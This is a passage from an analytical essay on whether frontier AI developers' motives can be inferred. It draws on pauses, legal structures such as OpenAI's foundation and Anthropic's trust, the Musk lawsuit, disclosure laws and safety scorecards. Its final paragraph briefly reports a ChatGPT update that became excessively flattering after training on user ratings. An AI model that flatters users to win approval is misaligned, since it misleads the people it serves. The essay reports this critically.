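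*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. This hypothesis fits both lists. Anthropic's sacrifices so far would be small because the large one, the pause, is still to come. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, in which case the decisive evidence of its motive may never appear.

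### OpenAI's comparable claim

OpenAI has made a similar claim about how much its August 2026 pause set back its research. This claim is easier to check in one respect, because the company announced when it stopped and restarted training.

But OpenAI's safety policy had already tied the company's hands, in CSET's terms, and the Hugging Face break-in gave any company a reason to stop, so many market-driven developers would have paused too. Suppose 90% of benefit-driven developers and 60% of market-driven ones would have done so. An observer who began with a 50% estimate that OpenAI was benefit-driven should then raise it to 60%. A year-long pause without any break-in would be stronger evidence. If 20% of benefit-driven developers and 1% of market-driven ones would pause that way, seeing one do so should raise the estimate from 50% to 95%. Most developers of either kind would not, so the fact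 that OpenAI or Anthropic has not stopped for a year should lower the estimate only to about 45%.

### Sincere people under pressure

All these calculations assume that the two kinds of developer behave differently. Strong incentives can make them behave alike, as in the payoff table, where a benefit-driven developer races if its rival does. Suppose competition reduces the share of benefit-driven developers that keep the pledge from 80% to 50%, while the market-driven share stays at 40%. Keeping the pledge then raises the estimated probability that a developer is benefit-driven only from 50% to 56%, and breaking it lowers that probability only to 45%. Critics who treat every broken promise as proof of bad faith overlook this effect of competition. The public still has reason to worry, because half of even the benefit-driven developers in this example break the pledge.

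Sincerity may even make some conduct worse. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and to challenge the US government. People who are sure that the world is safer if they lead AI development can approve almost any commercial decision with a clear conscience. An outsider who established that they were sincere would still not know what limits they would keep to.

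Motives also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. An organisation's decision-makers are replaced, and those who stay may come to want different things, especially as they get close to gaining great power. Suppose a benefit-driven developer has a 10% chance each year of becoming market-driven, and market-driven developers never change back. Without new evidence, a 67% probability that a developer is benefit-driven falls to 49% after three years. What Anthropic's founders gave up in 2022 is therefore weak evidence about the motives of a listed company with new shareholders.

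Patell and Guest pair this with a power shift problem, in which costs that deter an actor today may look trivial once AI has made it much richer. A developer that gives up $1 billion to avoid a small risk has shown how it acts when $1 billion is at stake. If it later believes that moving a month faster would win it a market worth trillions, its earlier restraint is weak evidence of what it will choose then.

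## Does a developer's legal structure hold it to its mission?

The people who run a developer may leave, or change their minds once more money is at stake. A promise lasts longer if somebody else can enforce it, so OpenAI and Anthropic gave unusual powers to people who are not supposed to profit from the company. How well those powers protect the mission depends on who appoints and removes the directors, who can sue if the company abandons its purpose, and who gets the surplus.

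### Why people trust nonprofits

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained in 1980 why a legal form could be evidence of good faith. Someone who pays a relief organisation $100 to feed people abroad can't see how much food arrives. The owner of a for-profit relief company could send $60 worth and keep the rest. A nonprofit can earn a surplus too, but it can't legally distribute that money to the people who control it. Its managers therefore gain less by cheating, which gives donors who can't check the work a reason to prefer a nonprofit.

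Customers of an AI company can't see how carefully it tested a model, and the public sees even less. Founders who give up their claim on the profits signal that they have other motives, since the sacrifice would be unattractive to someone who wanted the money.

But the ban on distributing profits does not stop a nonprofit's managers from paying themselves well, or from wanting fame, power or the distinction of being first. The models of racing assume only that each team wants the prize for itself, even if that prize isn't money. And while the donors Hansmann describes can stop giving, most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm never chose the developer.

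### Five legal forms

Frontier developers have used several forms, which differ in who holds power and who gets the money.

| Form | Who appoints and removes directors | Who can sue over the mission | Who gets the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit (OpenAI from 2015) | Usually the existing directors | The state attorney general, and donors in limited cases | Nobody, since it stays in the organisation |
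| Capped-profit subsidiary (OpenAI from 2019) | The nonprofit parent | The attorney general, through the parent | Investors and staff up to a limit, then the nonprofit |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Shareholders |
| Public benefit corporation with a trust (Anthropic) | The trust for most seats, shareholders for the rest | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Shareholders |
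| Ordinary company with founder control (Meta) | The founder, through shares with extra votes | Nobody, unless the mission is also a legal duty | Shareholders |

Despite its name, the public benefit corporation is the legal structure that places the fewest requirements on a developer. In Delaware, shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit and purpose only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's share sale therefore made it much easier to bring such a case. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of the company is worth $30 billion, but shareholders now need only $2 million in shares, which was about 22,500 shares at the closing price on November 20.

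A lawsuit would still be hard to win. The law protects any decision that directors make with proper information and no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would approve of it. Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, calls the right to sue "a hollow remedy" because the harms from AI mostly fall on people who own no shares. He adds that Delaware does not require measurable goals or independent assessments, and that a company does not have to publish the report on its public benefit that it produces every two years.

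The form gives directors a better defence if shareholders sue them for delaying a profitable model for the public's sake. It permits a board to put safety ahead of profit, though it will rarely force it to. Marquis overlooks this protection in concluding that AI companies use the form for "ethics-washing".

### OpenAI from charity to company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no owners, a few months after Altman emailed Musk about building AI before Google. Musk contributed $38 million in its first years, but OpenAI came to want far more money than donors would give.

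In 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, set up a subsidiary that could take money from investors. The nonprofit kept control and capped the investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI later defended this arrangement in court as the only way to pay for large-scale AI development, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).

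The cap on investors' returns could do little to make OpenAI more careful. Until they reached the cap, its investors had the same reason as investors in any other company to want more revenue sooner. The cap mainly determined who would own an enormous fortune if AGI produced one. Restraint depended on the nonprofit's board, which could dismiss the chief executive and did not answer to investors.

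On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no board seat, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

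The directors had the legal right to refuse, but they would have been running a company with hardly any staff. This was a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous project. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about safety or the pace of development. Employees might have accepted a dismissal that the board could explain, or they might have rejected any dismissal that threatened their share sale.

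### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

The new structure, which removed the caps on profit, took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the rest.

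Suppose the old caps would have let investors and staff take $500 billion in total, a figure invented for illustration. If the company were worth $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, while its current 26% stake would be worth $104 billion. If the company were worth $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $1.5 trillion under the caps, but its stake would be worth only $520 billion. The two arrangements give it the same amount when the company is worth about $676 billion. The nonprofit therefore gave up the most in the scenario the caps were meant for, where AGI creates extraordinary wealth. It received a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which makes up for some of this loss.

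The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions:

1. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
2. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
3. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own standards for release.
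4. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the head of that committee, must not sit on the company's board.

The rule about safety decisions is stricter than ordinary public benefit law, which only requires directors to balance profit against purpose. An attorney general can also go to court without owning shares. But when the change took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. Even with two Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board, most could still serve on both.

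OpenAI's history still gives some support to Hansmann's theory. The attorneys general had leverage in 2025 because OpenAI had started as a charity. A developer that had started as an ordinary company would not have needed their approval to take uncapped investment.

### What the jury decided in Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late* reports that he wanted a court to remove both men and undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Press reports of the damages he sought range from $134 billion to more than $180 billion.

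Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. OpenAI replied that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that he had supported commercial structures while he was there. It also called the suit a tactic to slow a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Musk owned a rival developer, so he had an interest in hurting OpenAI, but that doesn't affect whether his donations carried conditions.

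On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. They concluded that he had known of the conduct he complained about by 2021, so his 2024 suit fell outside a three-year limit. The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

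The jury answered only the questions about the time limit. It did not decide whether OpenAI had owed Musk anything, whether it had betrayed its mission, or whether anyone had profited improperly. The verdict therefore neither vindicated OpenAI's conduct nor established that OpenAI was guilty and escaped on a technicality.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult, because when Musk learned of the conduct is a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Winning on the time limit alone would not settle the question about the mission.

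The case also shows a problem with relying on donors to defend a mission. Organisations usually move away from their purpose in small steps. The first step gives a donor little proof for a lawsuit, but the deadline to sue may pass before the change is obvious.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic relies on a trust that can elect most of its board. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general, because it has never been a charity. The trust holds Class T shares, which carry votes for directors but no claim on profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and says that the arrangements insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

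The trust acquired its power in stages, and since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of seven directors, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. It does not run the company. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the share prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to work through other people:

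1. They would have to learn of the danger in time. Anthropic must warn them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.
2. They would have to persuade their four directors, or replace them.
3. Those directors would have to outvote the other three and, if the chief executive resisted, dismiss him.
4. Staff and suppliers would have to accept the decision.

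OpenAI's board was able to dismiss its chief executive in 2023, but it then lost the staff's support. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's trust would do better, because no public dispute has tested it.

The trust has also been slow to use its powers. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. If the two groups had disagreed, Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken the tie under the charter of the time. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reading of an older charter from 2024, criticized similar delays, including the failure to replace two trustees who had left. Trustees who expected to overrule management would have reason to fill an empty seat quickly, though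 a good candidate may just be hard to find.

### Who can change the trust?

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it called the arrangement an experiment and said that large enough majorities of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not tell how large these majorities had to be. If the investors whom the trust might need to overrule could abolish it, they could do so as soon as it made a decision they disliked.

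The company's charter is more reassuring. Under the 2024 version, changing the trust's powers required the approval of 75% of the board and a stockholder vote. On a board of seven, that would take six directors' votes, including at least three from directors the trust had chosen. In the September 2026 version, loops found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the separate trust agreement.

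That agreement was not public at the time. In late October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, said that most of the trust's rules were still undisclosed while Anthropic was already courting investors. The prospectus later clarified some of them. According to Zinner, the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and they serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

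A group that chooses its own successors is hard for investors to capture, but nobody outside it can hold it to account if it becomes passive. Of the four trustees in office in October, one runs a global health charity, one leads a national security think tank, one chaired the Federal Reserve and one is a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees could probably recognise a conflict of interest or a reckless executive. It is less clear that they could judge a disputed result about whether a model is deceiving its testers, unless they took independent technical advice.

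### What the share offering changed

Before the offering, holders of ordinary shares elected two directors, and outside investors with preferred shares elected one. The founders now control all three seats because their new share carries 50.1% of the general vote. The trust kept its four seats.

The founders would keep control even if they sold or gave away much of their own stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of them can't agree on how to vote, their share of the vote follows the votes of public shareholders. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would then be the main check on investors.

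For now the trust matters more as a counterweight to the founders. Under general Delaware law, both the board and the shareholders must vote to change the charter, so the founders could not drop the company's public benefit purpose without help from at least one of the trust's directors. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees own shares and mostly chose to work for these founders, so they are an unreliable check in the disputes where a check would matter most. They might still refuse to support the founders in something plainly reckless.

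### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, which Google refused in 2021. DeepMind is now part of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, though he owns a much smaller share of its stock. The founders of Alphabet and Meta could therefore put safety ahead of profit, or almost anything else ahead of safety, without fear of a shareholder revolt.

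Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. Marquis, a specialist in such companies, still described xAI as a public benefit corporation more than a year after the change. The status gives the public little protection when a company can drop it without even specialists noticing.

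### Does profit wear these structures down?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's will fail to hold the companies to their missions. It borrows the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how public companies tend to shed their social commitments over time.

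Their explanation begins with a takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bidder plans to raise a company's profits by polluting more, and offers shareholders $10 a share above the market price. A shareholder with ten shares would gain $100 by selling. She would give up $1,000 to prevent the pollution if the decision were hers. But if her shares have only a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing is worth one cent to her. She sells, and so do others who feel the same way. A board that wants to keep its job will therefore pollute before a bidder can make such an offer.

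Milton Friedman argued that companies should pursue profit and leave the harms they cause to governments. Hart and Zingales answer that regulation is imperfect and that avoiding a harm is often cheaper than repairing it. They suggest that founders protect a company's mission with special charter terms, shares with unequal votes, or a board like a charitable foundation's. Anthropic has used all of these in some form, and a hostile bidder can't outvote its founders.

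The chapter's own argument is that AI companies have guarded against shareholders, who have little power over them, when they should have guarded against employees who own shares and suppliers who have invested. It calls them superstakeholders, meaning people or firms that a company depends on and that also own a stake in its future profits. The main example is OpenAI in 2023, when Microsoft and the staff reversed the board's firing of Sam Altman, which no shareholder had the power to block.

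Anthropic faces the same pressure. Amazon owns 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, and their shares carry no votes on general matters. But both companies also supply its computing power. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A long pause might cause Anthropic to miss such targets just when it needed the money. Zinner rightly cautions that contractual rights are not evidence that a supplier has used them to press for anything.

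The share sale may have reduced this pressure for a while. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from it, and about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. At that rate, the money would cover its commitments for more than a year and a half, before salaries and other costs. A board that ordered a pause of a few months would not bankrupt the company. But employees can now see every day what their shares are worth and what a delay would cost them.

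One objection to the idea of amoral drift is that superstakeholders do not always want profit above all else. Some employees joined because of the mission, and senior staff at several AI companies signed the July 2026 statement in favour of slowing down. The OpenAI staff who demanded Altman's return may have been protecting their shares, a leader they trusted, or both. Another objection is that the drift does not always go one way, since the attorneys general forced OpenAI to let its nonprofit keep the control it had been about to lose.

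A company can also change its structure without changing its motive, if its leaders believe that only a well-funded developer can make AI safe. This defence is less convincing when the company removes a limit that wasn't preventing it from raising enough money. OpenAI raised billions under its profit cap, although it argued that it needed a simpler structure to raise much more.

The theory is also hard to test on two companies. OpenAI is more commercial than it was in 2015, but it should be compared with what it would have become without a nonprofit in control. xAI, which had much weaker protection, gave up its public purpose within about a year. That fits the view that stronger structures slow drift from the mission, but Musk's preferences could explain it just as well.

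If superstakeholders are the problem, changing how companies pay them may help more than adding another board. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock. At the closing price on November 20, each founder's roughly 240 million shares were worth about $21 billion, so the pledge would leave each with about $4 billion. This weakens their financial motive without removing it, and it doesn't address their desire to win.

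Marquis proposes that companies write measurable safety goals into their governing documents and tie bonuses and promotions to them. An employee with $1 million in shares might lose a fifth of that value if the company delayed a model for a year. A $200,000 bonus for meeting a safety standard that required the delay would offset the loss. Someone outside the company would have to judge whether it had met the standard, because its managers, like its other employees, would have a financial reason to say it had.

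## What do public disclosures show about a developer?

An outsider could judge a bonus scheme like the one Marquis proposes only if the company published the safety goal, the size of the bonus and the result. Frontier developers publish a lot about their safety policies and test results, but most of it shows what a company did, not why. A few kinds of disclosure concern choices that a developer might make differently depending on whether it mainly wanted to benefit people or capture the market.

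| Disclosure | What it could reveal about motive | Who must publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Board powers and investor rights | Who can stop a release, and who can punish a delay | Companies listed in the US |
| Share of computing power spent on safety | How much speed the developer gives up | Nobody |
| Executive pay and shares | Whether managers earn more for growth than for safety | Companies listed in the US |
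| Lobbying records | Whether private requests match public positions | Companies that lobby the US government, but only their spending and topics |
| Safety frameworks | What the developer promised before the promise became expensive | Large developers under California law, and under New York law from 2027 |
| Model reports | What it knew about a model's dangers when it released it | The same developers |
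| Incident reports | Whether it admits failures that outsiders have not noticed | Nobody, though some laws require reports to the authorities |
| Rules on whistleblowing | Whether staff can safely contradict the official account | Nobody, though California protects some staff who report dangers |

The share of computing power that a developer devotes to safety research would be the most direct evidence, because a chip running safety experiments can't be used to compete with other developers at the same time. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence. *Fortune* reported the following May, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, that the team had never received close to that amount. OpenAI had published no figures that would have let outsiders check whether it was keeping the promise. A published share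 would also need a strict definition of safety research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could raise its reported share by relabelling work it was already doing.

Salaries reveal little about motives because founders' financial interests usually lie in shares and other investments. Altman, for example, earned about $76,000 in 2023, according to the tax return of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. It would be more useful to know whether bonuses depend on revenue, launch dates or safety.

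American lobbying reports list a company's spending and the bills it discussed, but not which side it took. They could show that Anthropic had lobbied on a federal AI bill, but the public learned what the company wanted only when the press obtained its draft. Disclosure rules for political donations are uneven. Leading the Future, which backs candidates who favour light regulation of AI, must name its donors, who include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards, does not have to name its donors, but Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the group in February 2026.

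### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. If they change the framework materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to drop a promise quietly.

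SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so developers can now be fined for lying about it, but only up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public will see only anonymised summaries, so people can't use them to judge a particular company. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will impose similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) cites an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires independent audits.

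The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its code of practice is a voluntary way to comply. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that by late 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the whole code, xAI had signed part of it, and Meta had signed none. Signatories must give the regulator a description of how they intend a model to behave, along with its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives it. The code encourages them to publish this information but does not require it. The Act itself requires little public disclosure beyond a summary of the training data.

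Securities law covers much of what the AI laws leave out. A company that sells shares to the public must describe who controls it, what it pays its top executives, its major contracts and its risks, and it must keep reporting after the sale. Anthropic now has to do this. Much of the criticism of its incentives relies on documents that OpenAI, which is still private, has never had to produce, so comparisons between the two are lopsided. But even Anthropic does not have to report safety research separately from its other research spending.

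### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Few people have time to read all these documents, so several groups turn them into scores. In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The promises included testing their models for dangers and protecting their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept these promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

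The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items. Two of them scored every company on every item and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the items. OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, and Apple the lowest, 13.3%. Companies averaged only 17% on securing model weights, and eleven scored zero.

A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so some may have protected their weights well and said nothing about it. High scores can also be misleading. The best average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many companies got full marks because they made no models of that kind.

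The overall scores also depend on how finely the researchers divided each promise. They split public reporting into seven items and securing model weights into three, so a company could gain more than twice as much from good reports as from good security. The promises were also vague. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as keeping them, and that companies publish the evidence.

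### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, covering 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and a survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the results across areas.

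The table shows grades overall and in four of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
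| Z.ai | D− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D− |

The letters make small differences look larger. OpenAI's 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, the grade it had received in the previous edition.

The reviewers' comparisons of what companies say with what they do are better evidence of motive than the grades are. They found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had weakened earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Reviewers also saw a gap between what Demis Hassabis says about AI risk and what Google does on legislation, and they criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53. A company can oppose a bill because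 the bill is badly written, so the wording the company asked for matters more than its opposition. The evidence also predates OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's share sale.

### How one score is made

The index's score for whistleblowing policies depends partly on judgement. The Future of Life Institute drew up 29 items, mostly from international standards, and scored each from 0 to 10. It then sorted the items into five groups and averaged the group scores. The table shows the results for two companies, recalculated from the published item scores using this method and two others.

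| | Number of items | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for reporting | 8 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 7 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Investigations | 5 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Checks on the system itself | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Protections specific to AI safety | 4 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| **Average of the five groups (the index's method)** | | **5.7** | **5.4** |
| Average of all 29 items | | 5.9 | 5.8 |
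| Average without "checks on the system itself" | | 7.1 | 6.7 |

Anthropic's small lead comes mostly from the weighting. The four items on AI safety together count as much as the eight on reporting channels. If every item counted equally, the lead would almost disappear.

Both companies scored zero on all five items about checks on the system, such as training staff and storing reports securely. The institute gave a zero wherever it had no information. It is hard to believe that two companies of this size have no secure way to store a complaint, so these zeros probably reflect a lack of information. Leaving out these five items would raise both companies' scores by more than a point.

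The scores also measure a policy's text rather than employees' actual rights. Anthropic got a zero for not promising feedback within three months. But SB 53 already requires large developers to send monthly updates to employees in certain safety roles who report a serious danger through the company's anonymous channel.

The expert panel then combined this score with evidence about company structure and past conduct. It gave Anthropic a B for governance and OpenAI a C, though their whistleblowing policies scored almost the same. OpenAI's dismissal of an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature counted against it. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, and a reviewer outside the company can't tell whether that was the real reason. The evidence against Meta was clearer. Its policy scored a respectable 4.7, but the company was enforcing an agreement that exposed a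 former director to a $50,000 penalty each time she disparaged it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues graded companies on openness, not on whether their practices were good. They scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items covering the resources behind a model, the model itself and its use. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could respond before the scores became final.

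The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. One item covered how a company divides computing power among its teams, which is close to the figure an outsider would need to estimate its safety effort. IBM, Writer and DeepSeek disclosed this, while Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on all nine items about computing power.

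The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not comparable because only nine of the 100 items stayed the same and only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from fourteen. Wan and colleagues provide better evidence that openness has declined, having found that some companies stopped publishing information they used to publish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also concluded that frontier developers are disclosing less.

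IBM's score shows why openness is weak evidence that a company is benefit-driven. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are buying, and it advertises its models as trustworthy. Companies that sold only to businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as those that also sold to consumers. The five largest American developers in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little by reaching the top. A company determined to capture the market would behave the same way.

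### What silence means

Outsiders can sometimes learn from what a company does not publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers spend between 0% and 20% of their computing power on safety and that each wants to look careful. If publishing the figure cost nothing, a developer at 20% would publish it. Outsiders would then lower their estimates for the developers that stayed silent, so a developer at 19% would publish too, and so on down towards 0%. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both analysed this process, known as unravelling, in 1981.

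In reality, publishing hurts a developer because rivals learn from it. If that harm is as bad for the developer as looking 3 percentage points less careful, developers that spend more than 6% publish and the rest stay silent. Outsiders should then guess that a silent developer spends 3%, the average for that group. If the harm is worse than looking 10 points less careful, nobody publishes, and the best guess about any developer remains 10%. A scorecard that treats silence as zero is therefore too harsh on silent developers by an average of 3 points in the first case and 10 in the second.

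A company's silence is most informative when similar companies have disclosed the same information. Hardly any frontier developers publish how they divide their computing power, so we learn little about OpenAI in particular from its not doing so. xAI did not answer the 2026 safety survey, although it had answered before and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all answered this time. That is better evidence that xAI gives low priority to safety, or at least to explaining its approach to safety.

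### Problems with grading

Companies learn to write their disclosures to fit the transparency index's scoring criteria. Their scores rose by almost 10 points on average after they saw the first results and responded, and one company gained 19. Some of the increase came from correcting mistakes and some from new information. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they prevent theft of their model weights, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. But a company can often satisfy a yes-or-no item with one carefully worded paragraph, and may not change its practices.

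Graders can also have stakes in the results. The AI Safety Index gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The Future of Life Institute, which produces the index, organised that statement. The index also gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, but his company xAI received an F, which suggests that the donation did not lead to favourable treatment. One of the leaders of the transparency index helped write the EU code of practice, and another took a job at Google after the scores were final. The paper discloses both facts, so readers can allow for them.

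Too much disclosure can also be dangerous, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. That risk is a weaker excuse for saying nothing. Wang and colleagues found that at least one company had met each of their items on securing weights, so a general description seems possible. SB 53 lets developers remove details that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets. Readers then can't tell whether a passage was removed to protect a secret or to hide something embarrassing. Only someone with access to non-public information could check.

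### Disclosing how the money is made

All these scorecards pay more attention to models and policies than to how companies make money. The AI Disclosures Project, led by the economist Ilan Strauss and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly at the Social Science Research Council, argues that this leaves out a major source of risk. A product's dangers depend on what its maker is trying to increase, such as revenue, new subscribers or time spent using it.

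O'Reilly compares the disclosures he wants to financial accounts. Businesses kept accounts to manage themselves long before governments required standard ones. AI companies also manage themselves with numbers, and he thinks they should report the measures they use in a standard form that outsiders can compare. That would make it harder for a company to publish one set of figures and run the business on another.

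In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It later said that training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. A report on the measures that decided the release would have shown how OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts against its users' approval, while a report on the model's ability to help build weapons would have shown none of this.

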